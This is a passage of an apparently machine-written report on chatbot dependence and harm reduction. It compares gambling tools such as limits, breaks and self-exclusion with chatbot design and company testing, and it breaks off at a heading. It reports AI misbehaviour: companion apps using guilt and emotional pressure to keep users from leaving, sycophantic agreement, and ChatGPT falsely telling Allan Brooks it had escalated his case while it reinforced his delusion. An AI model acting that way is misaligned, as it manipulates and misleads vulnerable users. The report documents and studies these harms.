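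These signs are based on expert judgement. They are sensible, and interference with daily life is close to what a survey of harms would measure. But the advisory does not define "excessive", and it calls for research into the signals that an attachment has become unhealthy, which suggests that nobody has properly tested the signs it lists.

Syracuse University calls its advice to students "AI Harm Reduction Tips". Its *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* recommends balancing time spent with AI, checking its answers, telling a mental health provider about it, and not using it to discuss suicidal thoughts. The first tip is not to use AI for emotional support at all, but a later one allows it for the kind of general guidance someone might ask a friend for. A student upset after a row with a flatmate could reasonably think either tip applies.

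Telling students not to seek emotional support from AI is advice to abstain from one of its common uses. It may be good advice, but it doesn't help students who will seek that support anyway. Harm reduction advice for them might be to message a friend as well, or to wait until morning before acting on what the chatbot said.

Some recommendations have stronger evidence than others. The advice to check answers has the best support, which comes from the experiments on over-reliance. The warning that AI companions may reduce contact with other people has some support from trials of general chatbot use. The advice to "balance your time" is based on correlations.

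Both organisations advise against replacing a therapist with a chatbot. The APA bases this partly on known cases of unsafe replies and partly on a lack of good trials. It reports links between some apps built for mental health and lower stress, loneliness and depression, but says studies of general-purpose chatbots do not allow strong conclusions. The unsafe replies are reason enough to send a person in danger to human help. For someone with mild anxiety and a six-month wait for therapy, the advisory does not settle whether a chatbot is better than nothing, which is the comparison that matters.

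Telling a clinician about chatbot use is also untested, but it has little downside if the clinician takes it seriously. 404 Media's *Inside 'AI Addiction' Support Groups* reports that several people turned to online groups because their therapists had not taken it seriously or because they did not know where else to go. The APA wants clinicians to raise the subject and agree with patients on how and when to use a chatbot. It suggests that a socially anxious patient might practice introductions with a chatbot, as long as the patient then tries them with people.

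Users give each other similar advice. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people in online discussions reminded one another that a chatbot can bring relief but should not become their main source of support. They generally did not tell each other to stop, an approach close to harm reduction.

### What people who tried to cut down found helpful

Most accounts of cutting down come from Reddit. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 32% described it getting in the way of other tasks, 23% described trying and failing to cut down, and 19% described feeling bad without it.

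The researchers could sort 224 of the accounts by type. The largest group, 125, were absorbed in role-play, often with several fictional characters and continuing storylines. Another 86 were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 could not stop asking it questions. Most research on problematic use is about companionship, so advice based on it may overlook people who are absorbed in role-play.

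Seventy-nine accounts rated something the person had tried. The table shows the four most common approaches.

| What people tried | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or cutting down directly, often by deleting the app | 28 | 13 found it helpful, 15 did not |
| A similar activity without a chatbot, such as writing stories | 12 | Nearly all role-players who tried this or a hobby found it helpful |
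| A hobby | 8 | As above |
| Spending more time with people | 7 | All 4 people attached to a companion found it helpful, and none of the 3 role-players did |

The pattern makes sense, since writing can replace the stories a person misses but not the company. But the last row is based on seven people, and the Reddit sample is distorted because someone who deleted the app and never thought about it again has little reason to post in a recovery forum. Deletion may therefore work better than it appears to here.

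*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) similarly found that teenagers most often wanted to cut down on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, because they gradually realised how much it had harmed their lives. Many moved away from it once they began making new social contacts. Others quit in annoyance when the company tightened its filters, including one who left after "even hugs started getting blocked".

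Relapse is common in these stories. 404 Media describes Nathan, who lay awake talking to Character.AI as a high school student. At a sleepover he wished he could leave his friends to talk to the characters, and he deleted the app the next morning. He later reinstalled it and used it for a few months before deleting it again. David, a 40-year-old web developer, sometimes spent eight hours of a working day on chatbots. He could stop for a week or two before starting again. He was learning Japanese to occupy himself instead.

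Some chatbots make it harder to stop using them. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs, which left users feeling responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. A user who feels this way may need to know that the guilt comes from the product's behaviour and that no one suffers if she logs off.

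*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities. Of the 1,185 posts in the breakdown, 15% were mainly about dependence, 13% about relapse, recovery and support, and 6% about coping and harm reduction. One of the communities discusses the dangers of AI in general, so these figures do not show how common each problem is among chatbot users. The descriptions of recovery are more useful, and include rebuilding routines, seeing others and setting boundaries. Many people resisted being treated as irrational.

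#### Peer support groups

Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), a fellowship modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week. K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), a summary of reporting by *Wired*, says that chatbot users have been joining ITAA in growing numbers, but gives no count.

ITAA is more flexible than its twelve-step model suggests. Its guide *Recovering from AI Addiction* advises members to identify the behaviours that cause them trouble and abstain from those. Some give up chatbots entirely, while others use them only as needed for work. For example, a programmer could keep using a coding assistant but give up late-night role-play.

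ITAA supports its approach with a review which found that Alcoholics Anonymous helps people stay sober, but no trial has tested such meetings for chatbot use. ITAA also offers a ten-question self-test that covers binges, broken resolutions and lying about use. It recommends seeking support after "several" yes answers, with no evidence for a particular threshold.

The Human Line is a support group for people who have had delusions or unhealthy attachments involving chatbots, and for their families. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports around 200 members. One member, James, spent $900 on a computer to free what he believed was a sentient ChatGPT. He says people in the group, unlike the chatbot, disagree with him and take longer to reply. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, members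 are online at all hours so people can turn to them instead of an AI.

Members say that human contact helped them recover, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have recovered anyway. The moderators say the group does not replace therapy. The group can also be hard on relatives. Dex, a co-founder whose marriage ended after his wife came to believe she was contacting spirits through ChatGPT, says people who have just come out of a delusion may still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets families.

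### Practices for a heavy user who does not want to quit

The evidence supports a few modest practices. In the table, "moderate" means at least one randomised experiment tested something similar, "weak" means the support comes from cases or people's own accounts, and "judgement" means experts recommend the practice but nobody has tested it. People who have suicidal thoughts, or whose friends say they are losing touch with reality, need help from a person first.

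| Practice | Strength of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When learning something, try it alone first and then ask for a hint | Moderate | The hint-only chatbot in the Turkish school experiment did not measurably reduce learning |
| Open the source before acting on advice about money, health or the law | Moderate | Clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers |
| Contact another person every day, even briefly | Moderate | Students who texted a fellow student became less lonely |
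| Set a time to stop at night and leave the phone in another room | Weak | Lost sleep recurs in accounts of compulsive use and delusions, but nobody has tested this rule |
| Replace some sessions with an activity that meets the same need | Weak | Nearly all the role-players on Reddit who tried this found it helpful |
| Tell a friend or clinician what the chatbot is for and how often it is used | Judgement | The APA recommends telling health providers |

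A randomised trial also supports taking a two-week break, but few of its participants used ChatGPT as a companion. A widower who cannot sleep when his companion chatbot is down for a weekend would do better to start by phoning his sister two evenings a week and talking to the chatbot on the other five.

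## Do break reminders, time limits and self-exclusion work?

Someone who plans to stop using a chatbot at midnight may not want to stop when midnight comes. Gambling companies have offered tools for the same problem since the 2000s, including spending limits, breaks in play, messages and self-exclusion. The most effective tools tend to be ones gamblers can't dismiss with a click, and even these work less well when another gambling site is available. Chatbot companies have mostly adopted the gentler tools. No published trial seems to have tested whether these change how much people use a chatbot or how they feel.

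The gambling evidence has gaps too. In *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023) reviewed research based on gambling companies' records. They found support for limits, messages and feedback in the short term, but few studies of long-term effects. Many of the studies came from the same few companies and research teams. The records show what people bet, which is only a rough guide to how much harm they suffer.

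### Limits on money and time

A deposit limit lets gamblers decide how much to spend before they start playing, when they are calmer. Once they reach it, the site refuses further deposits until the week or month ends. Few people set one unprompted. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.3% used the tool. Heavy gamblers who set a limit went on to cut their spending more than those who did not, but they may already have decided to cut down.

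Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether prompting people to set a deposit limit would reduce their gambling. A Finnish gambling site randomly assigned 4,328 new customers, who mainly played online slot machines, to see a prompt at one of three points or not at all. The researchers tracked their losses for 90 days.

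| When the prompt appeared | Customers who set a limit | Customers who lost money overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 79.1% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 80.5% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 77.5% |

The prompts led many more people to set limits but did not significantly reduce losses, even among the most active tenth of customers. Customers could choose any limit, and some chose several hundred euros a week. About a third of the prompted customers who set a limit later raised or removed it, although the change took effect only after seven days. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that the people who most needed a limit had not set one, had set it too high or had not kept it.

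This trial tested prompts to set a limit, so it leaves open whether limits themselves work. The prompts led about 29 more customers per hundred to set one. If limits cut those customers' losses by a third, average losses across the prompted groups would fall by only about a tenth, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Ivanova and colleagues say a proper test would randomly assign people to a mandatory limit of a fixed size.

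Without such a trial, the evidence on mandatory limits comes from companies and governments that have imposed them. A limit can be too high to make a difference. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied 47,000 customers of the betting site bwin, which capped everyone's deposits. Only 160 customers went over the cap, and the gambling of those 160 became slightly worse afterwards.

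Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, is stricter and lets customers lose no more than 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) a month on its online casino, bingo and scratch cards. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, found that the number of hour-long sessions on its site fell through late April and jumped on 1 May. They attribute this partly to heavy gamblers who had reached their April limit. So the cap seems to stop some people from gambling on that site until the month ends.

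A time limit on one service cannot stop people from switching to another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Swedish government imposed a weekly deposit limit that applied separately at each gambling company. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy gamblers who had reached the limit at one company. Many said the limit had helped them, and problem gamblers viewed it somewhat more favourably than others did. But many had gone on to gamble with other companies, and at-risk gamblers were especially likely to have moved to other online casinos.

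Time is a less reliable measure of gambling harm than money. Riley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slowed an online roulette wheel for some of 1,002 gamblers. People with the slower wheel played for longer but bet less money, so using a time limit to identify harm would have made them seem worse off.

Chatbot users don't place bets, so the nearest equivalent to a gambling stake limit is a limit on hours or messages. Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's have been able to set quiet hours when the teenager can't use it. In late 2025, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending such chat for them. Neither company has published a trial of these limits. A teenager can also get round quiet hours by using ChatGPT without logging in or by opening another chatbot.

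Blocking a chatbot at certain times of day probably suits compulsive use better than capping the daily total. A student who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. is losing sleep, and blocking it from midnight would address that. A two-hour daily allowance might run out at 7 p.m. or still let her start at 1 a.m.

Chatbot companies could test mandatory limits more easily than gambling companies could. They already cap the number of messages for many customers, mainly to control costs. A company could vary that cap at random, with exceptions for anyone in crisis, and ask people about their sleep, mood and contact with others.

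### Breaks in play

Breaks interrupt gambling that may have become automatic. Norsk Tipping's site already locked customers out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous gambling. For five weeks in 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned 21,129 customers to breaks of different lengths and measured how soon they gambled again after the break.

| Length of break | Half of players resumed within | A quarter stayed away for at least |
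|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes |

The five-minute break therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one. Including the break itself, a typical player stopped for about two minutes with the shortest break and more than 21 minutes with the longest.

The likely reason is that people will watch a countdown for 90 seconds but find something else to do if it lasts 15 minutes. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, looked at what players did during the breaks. Players logged out more often during longer breaks. Those who logged out stayed away longest, and those who simply waited came back soonest. Adding a logout button to the 90-second break lengthened the pause by about a quarter in the first analysis. Some of the people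 who logged out may already have wanted to stop and needed only an opportunity.

The trial found that long breaks led players to pause for longer, but it did not show that they gambled less overall. Players bet about as much in the hour after a long break as after a short one. When the site went back to 90-second breaks, most of the effect disappeared. Only players who had been through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still paused for noticeably longer than before.

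In an earlier laboratory study of 141 students, those who had to stop for eight minutes reported stronger cravings than those who stopped for three, which raised the concern that breaks make people crave the game more. The Norwegian players showed no sign of this, since those with longer breaks neither hurried back nor raised their bets. They were real gamblers who had been playing for an hour, while the students had played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes.

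Longer breaks may work better. Riley and colleagues describe a European gambling company that imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who made ten deposits within 24 hours. Among about 2,000 British players, 45% stopped gambling for the day when they reached the break. But everyone who met the threshold got the break, so it is unclear how many would have stopped without it.

Chatbot break prompts are much weaker than any of these. In August 2025 OpenAI began asking ChatGPT users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Users can carry on with one click. Character.AI introduced a similar notice that appears after an hour. Neither prompt locks users out. Since even a 90-second lockout barely delayed gamblers, a prompt that people can dismiss at once is unlikely to do much for a student who is chatting late into the night.

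Session length may also be the wrong trigger for break reminders. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that frequent use, and changes in use over time, may be better signs of dependence than long sessions. Someone who opens a chatbot 30 times a day for two minutes would never see a reminder, and neither would the widower who uses one for half an hour each evening.

A company could instead lock chatbot users out for 15 minutes, but unlike a gambling break, the lock could cut off someone who is describing suicidal thoughts. The chatbot would need to detect such conversations reliably, keep them open and direct the person to human help.

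### Messages and personalised feedback

Some gambling sites show everyone the same warning, while others tell each gambler how much they have spent or how they compare with other players. Riley and colleagues found mixed results for general warnings. In one laboratory experiment, players raised their average bets after a message asked them to reflect on their gambling. In another, players slowed down after a message that a jackpot had expired. That message removed a reason to play, which may be why it worked better than asking players to reflect.

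There is more evidence on personalised feedback. *Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder* (Smith, Free and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 randomised trials with 9,869 participants. At the first follow-up, after about seven weeks on average, people who received feedback were 0.06 standard deviations better off on measures of gambling and its harms than people who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. At the last follow-up, after about 30 weeks on average, the difference was 0.10 standard deviations and statistically significant. This effect is small, about the size of the fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI.

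The apparent growth over time may not be real, because fewer trials reported later results. An earlier meta-analysis found a larger effect of 0.20, but some of its trials combined feedback with cognitive behavioural therapy workbooks, which reduce gambling on their own.

Feedback reduced harm and spending slightly more than gambling frequency, which hardly changed. This fits the aim of harm reduction, which is to reduce harm even if people gamble as often. The effect was larger when a therapist delivered the feedback (0.18) than when none did (0.03). Those figures come from different trials with different participants, so the therapist may not explain the whole difference. In the Norwegian experiment, telling players during a break how much they had won or lost that day did not significantly lengthen their pause.

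A chatbot company could send users a weekly summary of their hours of use, their late-night use and how they compare with other users. Judging by the gambling evidence, the summary alone would probably do little. It might help more if a clinician went through it with a patient and asked what the late-night conversations were for.

Feedback on how people use a chatbot may be more useful than feedback on how much they use it. Maier and colleagues showed people notes after each fraction problem. The notes reduced requests for full solutions, perhaps because people could still change their approach to the next one.

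### Friction between messages

Designers can also build a small obstacle into every exchange. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six such obstacles with an ordinary chatbot. Twenty-four people wrote a short paragraph with each version and one without AI. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and another asked users to draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's. A third hid the reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it unless the user kept resetting a timer. The fifth limited replies to one sentence, and the sixth answered only with questions.

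All six versions made people feel that the writing was more their own, and most also helped them remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the version that only asked questions, and 0.88 with no AI. Some participants found that the questions helped them work out what they thought, but one who already had an argument and wanted supporting facts found them frustrating.

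All six obstacles also increased frustration, and with each one people took longer on average than they did writing alone. In ordinary life, many would switch to a chatbot without the obstacle or stop using chatbots for the task. Some participants found ways round the obstacles even in a one-hour session. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

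These results concern cognitive reliance. Chen and Gero did not measure dependence or wellbeing, and did not intend the obstacles to reduce chatbot use. When replies were limited to one sentence, participants sent about six prompts per task instead of two. Shorter replies from a companion chatbot might also lengthen conversations.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders can do harm. People who seek out a chatbot for company usually know what it is, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Some confide in it because it is not a person who might judge them. For someone with nobody else to talk to, being told again that their one source of support is not human could deepen the loneliness that led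 them to it.

Supporters of disclosure reply that some users do come to misunderstand what they are talking to, like James of the Human Line group, who came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient. For similar reasons, Kumari and Otermans want chatbots to explain their limits. Another argument is that a company whose chatbot claims to have feelings has given users a false impression and ought to correct it.

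Nobody has published a trial of the reminders, so both sides argue mostly from individual cases and from research on how people relate to chatbots. If the reminders work like general gambling warnings, most users will ignore them, and both the benefit and the harm will be small. But the people each side worries about are unusual, and a small average effect across all users could hide a serious effect on them.

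The disagreement is partly about timing. A clear statement when someone first opens the chatbot, and an honest answer whenever they ask, would achieve much of what disclosure is meant to do. Repeating the statement every few hours adds little for a widower who has known for a year that his companion is software, and it might interrupt him when he is distressed. Repetition could be more useful for someone who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious, although a standard notice may not persuade a person with a fixed delusion. Researchers could compare initial disclosure with repeated reminders in a randomised trial, measuring loneliness and distress as well as what users believe.

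### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion is the strongest of the voluntary tools. A gambler asks a company to bar them for a set period and usually can't reverse the decision immediately. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* (Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier review, which found that self-exclusion had a moderate effect but that few people used it and many broke their exclusion.

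In one study in Riley and colleagues' review, people who excluded themselves had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months later, though about a fifth had tried to get back in. In another, about a third had gambled at a venue that was supposed to bar them. More than two-thirds of online poker players in a seven-year study returned to gambling after their first exclusion. Short exclusions seem to be the least effective. In a randomised trial, a seven-day ban reduced cravings but not gambling, and among heavier poker players, bans of under three months made no difference to later spending.

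A gambler barred from one site can join another, which national self-exclusion registers are meant to prevent. A single request to GAMSTOP in Great Britain or Spelpaus in Sweden covers every licensed online gambling company in the country. The companies must check customers' identities against the register as a condition of their licence. People who exclude themselves can still use unlicensed sites, and in an early Swedish survey more than a third of people who had used Spelpaus said they had gambled during their exclusion.

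Chatbot users have no self-exclusion register, but some exclude themselves informally. Zhu and colleagues found people online who had deliberately quit after noticing chatbots' effects on their mental health or daily life. The closest thing to a formal test is a trial by Zhao and colleagues, which assigned 306 people to a 14-day break from AI. Of these, 214 finished the study and complied fully, and they were paid to do so. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

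Staying away from an assistant is harder when people also need it for work. A gambler can give up slot machines completely without losing a job, but a programmer who spends his nights on role-play with a general-purpose assistant may have to use it again for work the next morning. In the trial, people without AI did not spend significantly more time working than the others, which suggests that many can manage without it for two weeks. But the researchers did not measure how much work participants got done, and some employers may not let their staff stop using AI.

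Rival chatbots are also easier to reach than rival casinos. Many need no payment or proof of identity, and some run on a person's own computer. A register like GAMSTOP would require every chatbot company to verify its users' identities, which would reduce everyone's privacy, including that of people who confide in a chatbot because it is anonymous. Blocking software on users' own devices avoids this, but users can remove it. In the study where a third of gamblers broke their exclusion, those who kept to it mostly did so because they feared the embarrassment of being caught. That social pressure is weaker for someone who can reopen a chatbot alone at home.

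Exclusion by a single company might work better for companion chatbots than for general-purpose ones. People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be less likely to switch to a rival, because it lacks the personality and shared history they are attached to, whereas someone who wants an essay written can use almost any assistant. However, an abrupt ban from a companion chatbot could also cause more distress.

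For people who need an assistant for work, a partial exclusion is more realistic. The programmer could ask the company to block role-play and all use after midnight but leave his coding help in place. He would have to wait a week to lift the block, much as the gamblers in Ivanova's study faced a delay when they raised their limits. He could still open another chatbot, but he would have to start his stories over, and on some nights that might be enough to make him go to bed instead.

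## What can companies change in the chatbot itself?

Limits and self-exclusion rely on users to restrain themselves. Companies can also change the chatbot itself, which protects people who would never use those tools. Gambling researchers have tested this approach on slot machines and found that some plausible changes have very little effect.

### What slot machines show

Speed of play was an obvious possible cause of gambling problems. A lottery player waits days for a result, but a slot machine can give one every three seconds, which leaves little time to take in a loss before the next bet. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies and found that players generally preferred faster games, which appealed particularly to people with gambling problems. In one small laboratory study, 9 of 15 problem gamblers kept playing a two-second game until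 the researchers told them to stop, compared with 1 of 15 other players.

Results from real venues were weaker. Louise Sharpe and colleagues observed 779 gamblers in Australia, some of them on machines slowed from 3.5 to 5 seconds a game. The slower machines made no significant difference to how long people played, how many bets they placed or how much they lost. The team also tested machines with a maximum stake of A$1 instead of A$10, and people on those machines played for less time and lost less money.

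Product features can affect people who had no problem before. In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, faster slot play impaired self-control among people who were not problem gamblers. But the Australian result shows that a feature can change how a game feels without changing how much people lose. Chatbot companies would need to test features one at a time and measure harm as well as use.

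### Features that may foster dependence

Six features of chatbots attract similar suspicion: flattery, claimed feelings, guilt-inducing farewells, memory, unprompted messages and rewards for returning.

Flattery comes largely from training. Companies train models to give replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it was too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In experiments reported later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict, yet people trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. That willingness gives companies a reason to leave flattery in, although it is not the same as dependence.

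A chatbot's claims to have feelings may affect people by changing what they think they are talking to. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that signs of warmth and personality lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, but they do not measure this mechanism. The best evidence is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which chatbot versions that were warmer and claimed feelings left people sadder when their conversations ended for the week.

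#### Farewells

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives it an opening to send a reply urging them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

They then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

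The audit does not show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. The researchers chose popular characters on three of the apps, and a character may cling to the user because its creator wrote it as jealous. But Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by asking 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's reply to the goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

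| Reply to the user's goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
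| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while the other replies angered them, so they wrote back to object. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

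Staying an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot does not show dependence. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, which De Freitas and colleagues had expected because guilt usually depends on an established bond. A widower who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might find it much harder to ignore a plea to stay. Companies have little reason to wait for a study of such users before removing these pleas, since users would lose almost nothing.

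#### Memory, unprompted messages and rewards

No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of the other three features on dependence. Memory makes a chatbot more useful but also harder to leave, because a rival has no information about the user's life. An unprompted message starts a conversation the user did not choose, perhaps at bedtime. A reward for returning, such as a streak that resets to zero after a missed day, gives people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to talk about.

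Memory and unprompted messages also have ordinary uses. For example, an assistant that works in the background needs to tell its user when a job is done. Companies could drop streaks more easily, because streaks don't improve the conversation. A company could test each feature by switching it off for a random group of users, then asking them about sleep, distress and time with other people as well as counting their visits.

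### What companies test for

OpenAI publishes results on emotional reliance in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Under the policy in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should also avoid romantic role-play and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

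Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is close to harm reduction, because the person can get help without having to stop using Claude.

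OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having software play a difficult user in a long conversation, then reports the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with company policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in ChatGPT in August scored 96.1%, down from 98.9% for the model it replaced, so the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. But OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable, and reports a statistically significant decline only on self-harm. A test that cannot reliably distinguish 1% from 4% could miss a change that affects many users.

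The simulated conversations are deliberately hard, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on the simulated conversations.

Progress has not been steady. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that an October 2025 update raised compliance in tests of emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-5.1 scored lower on such tests, though GPT-5.2 then improved on it. The company changes its tests over time, so scores from different reports are not directly comparable, but the drop is a reason to repeat the tests with every update.

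The tests also measure the chatbot's replies rather than their effect on users. A chatbot could comply with the policy in every message and still leave a user more attached after a month. To detect this, a company would have to follow users over time, as Kirk and colleagues did.

### Finding users at risk

Gambling companies, which record every deposit and bet, also look for individual customers in trouble. Analysts can compare the earlier records of customers who barred themselves from a site with those of other customers, then build a model that scores current customers for the same warning signs. Delfabbro and colleagues, one of whom worked for the gambling company Kindred, report that these signs include frequent deposits and intense or erratic play.

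Self-exclusion is an imperfect measure of harm, because some people bar themselves from gambling as a precaution, while others lose their savings without ever doing so. Delfabbro and colleagues found that few studies had checked companies' data against gamblers' own reports.

A chatbot company could look for similar signs in its account records, such as use that moves later into the night, sessions that get longer, or an account that someone repeatedly closes and reopens. These records are less intimate than conversations but also less informative, because the company can't tell from them whether a late-night user is a student losing sleep or a nurse on a night shift. Software that analyzes the conversations could separate such cases more accurately, but somebody has to act on the results.

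#### The Allan Brooks conversations

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced a user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts, which total more than a million words.

Adler ran some of the conversations through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released that March. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

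OpenAI had not committed to using these classifiers in ChatGPT, and Adler applied them only afterwards. His results show that OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged the conversation while it was going on, but not that staff ignored warnings at the time.

Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. The team replied first with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered, and then with general advice about chatbot errors. According to Fortune (2025), he was left feeling betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

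Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams properly and make chatbots answer honestly about their own abilities. Neither step requires software to detect users in trouble, and both would have helped Brooks, who had already reported his problem.

#### Why most alarms would be false

Brooks's conversations were extreme, and most cases would be harder to identify. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them are unhealthily attached to it, the rate OpenAI estimated for its weekly users in 2025. The company's detection software misses 10% of these users (a sensitivity of 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (a specificity of 99%).

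| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthily attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not unhealthily attached | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, are correct. The rest come from the far larger group of unaffected users. With 800 million users, the software would wrongly flag about 8 million people.

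Higher sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the software detected all 1,500 affected users, only 13% of its alarms would be correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 1,000 and make 57% of all alarms correct.

Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring several checks to agree before flagging a conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a test on 30 invented dialogues, ten of which showed a user forming a one-sided attachment. After each message, the researchers asked a Claude model five times whether the conversation showed such an attachment. When they required five yes answers, they caught all ten cases with no false alarms. When they required only three, they also flagged six of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely flattering.

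This result is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how the method would perform with real users. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, a test of 20 dialogues would have about a one in eight chance of producing no false alarms. Claude also wrote the dialogues it judged. The method needs about ten times as much text processing as an ordinary chatbot.

Companies may learn more from evidence that builds up over weeks than from checking the same message repeatedly. A single despairing message might be a scene from a novel, but ChatGPT agreed with Brooks for most of a month. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations, and has tested it on self-harm and violence.

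#### What to do with an uncertain alarm

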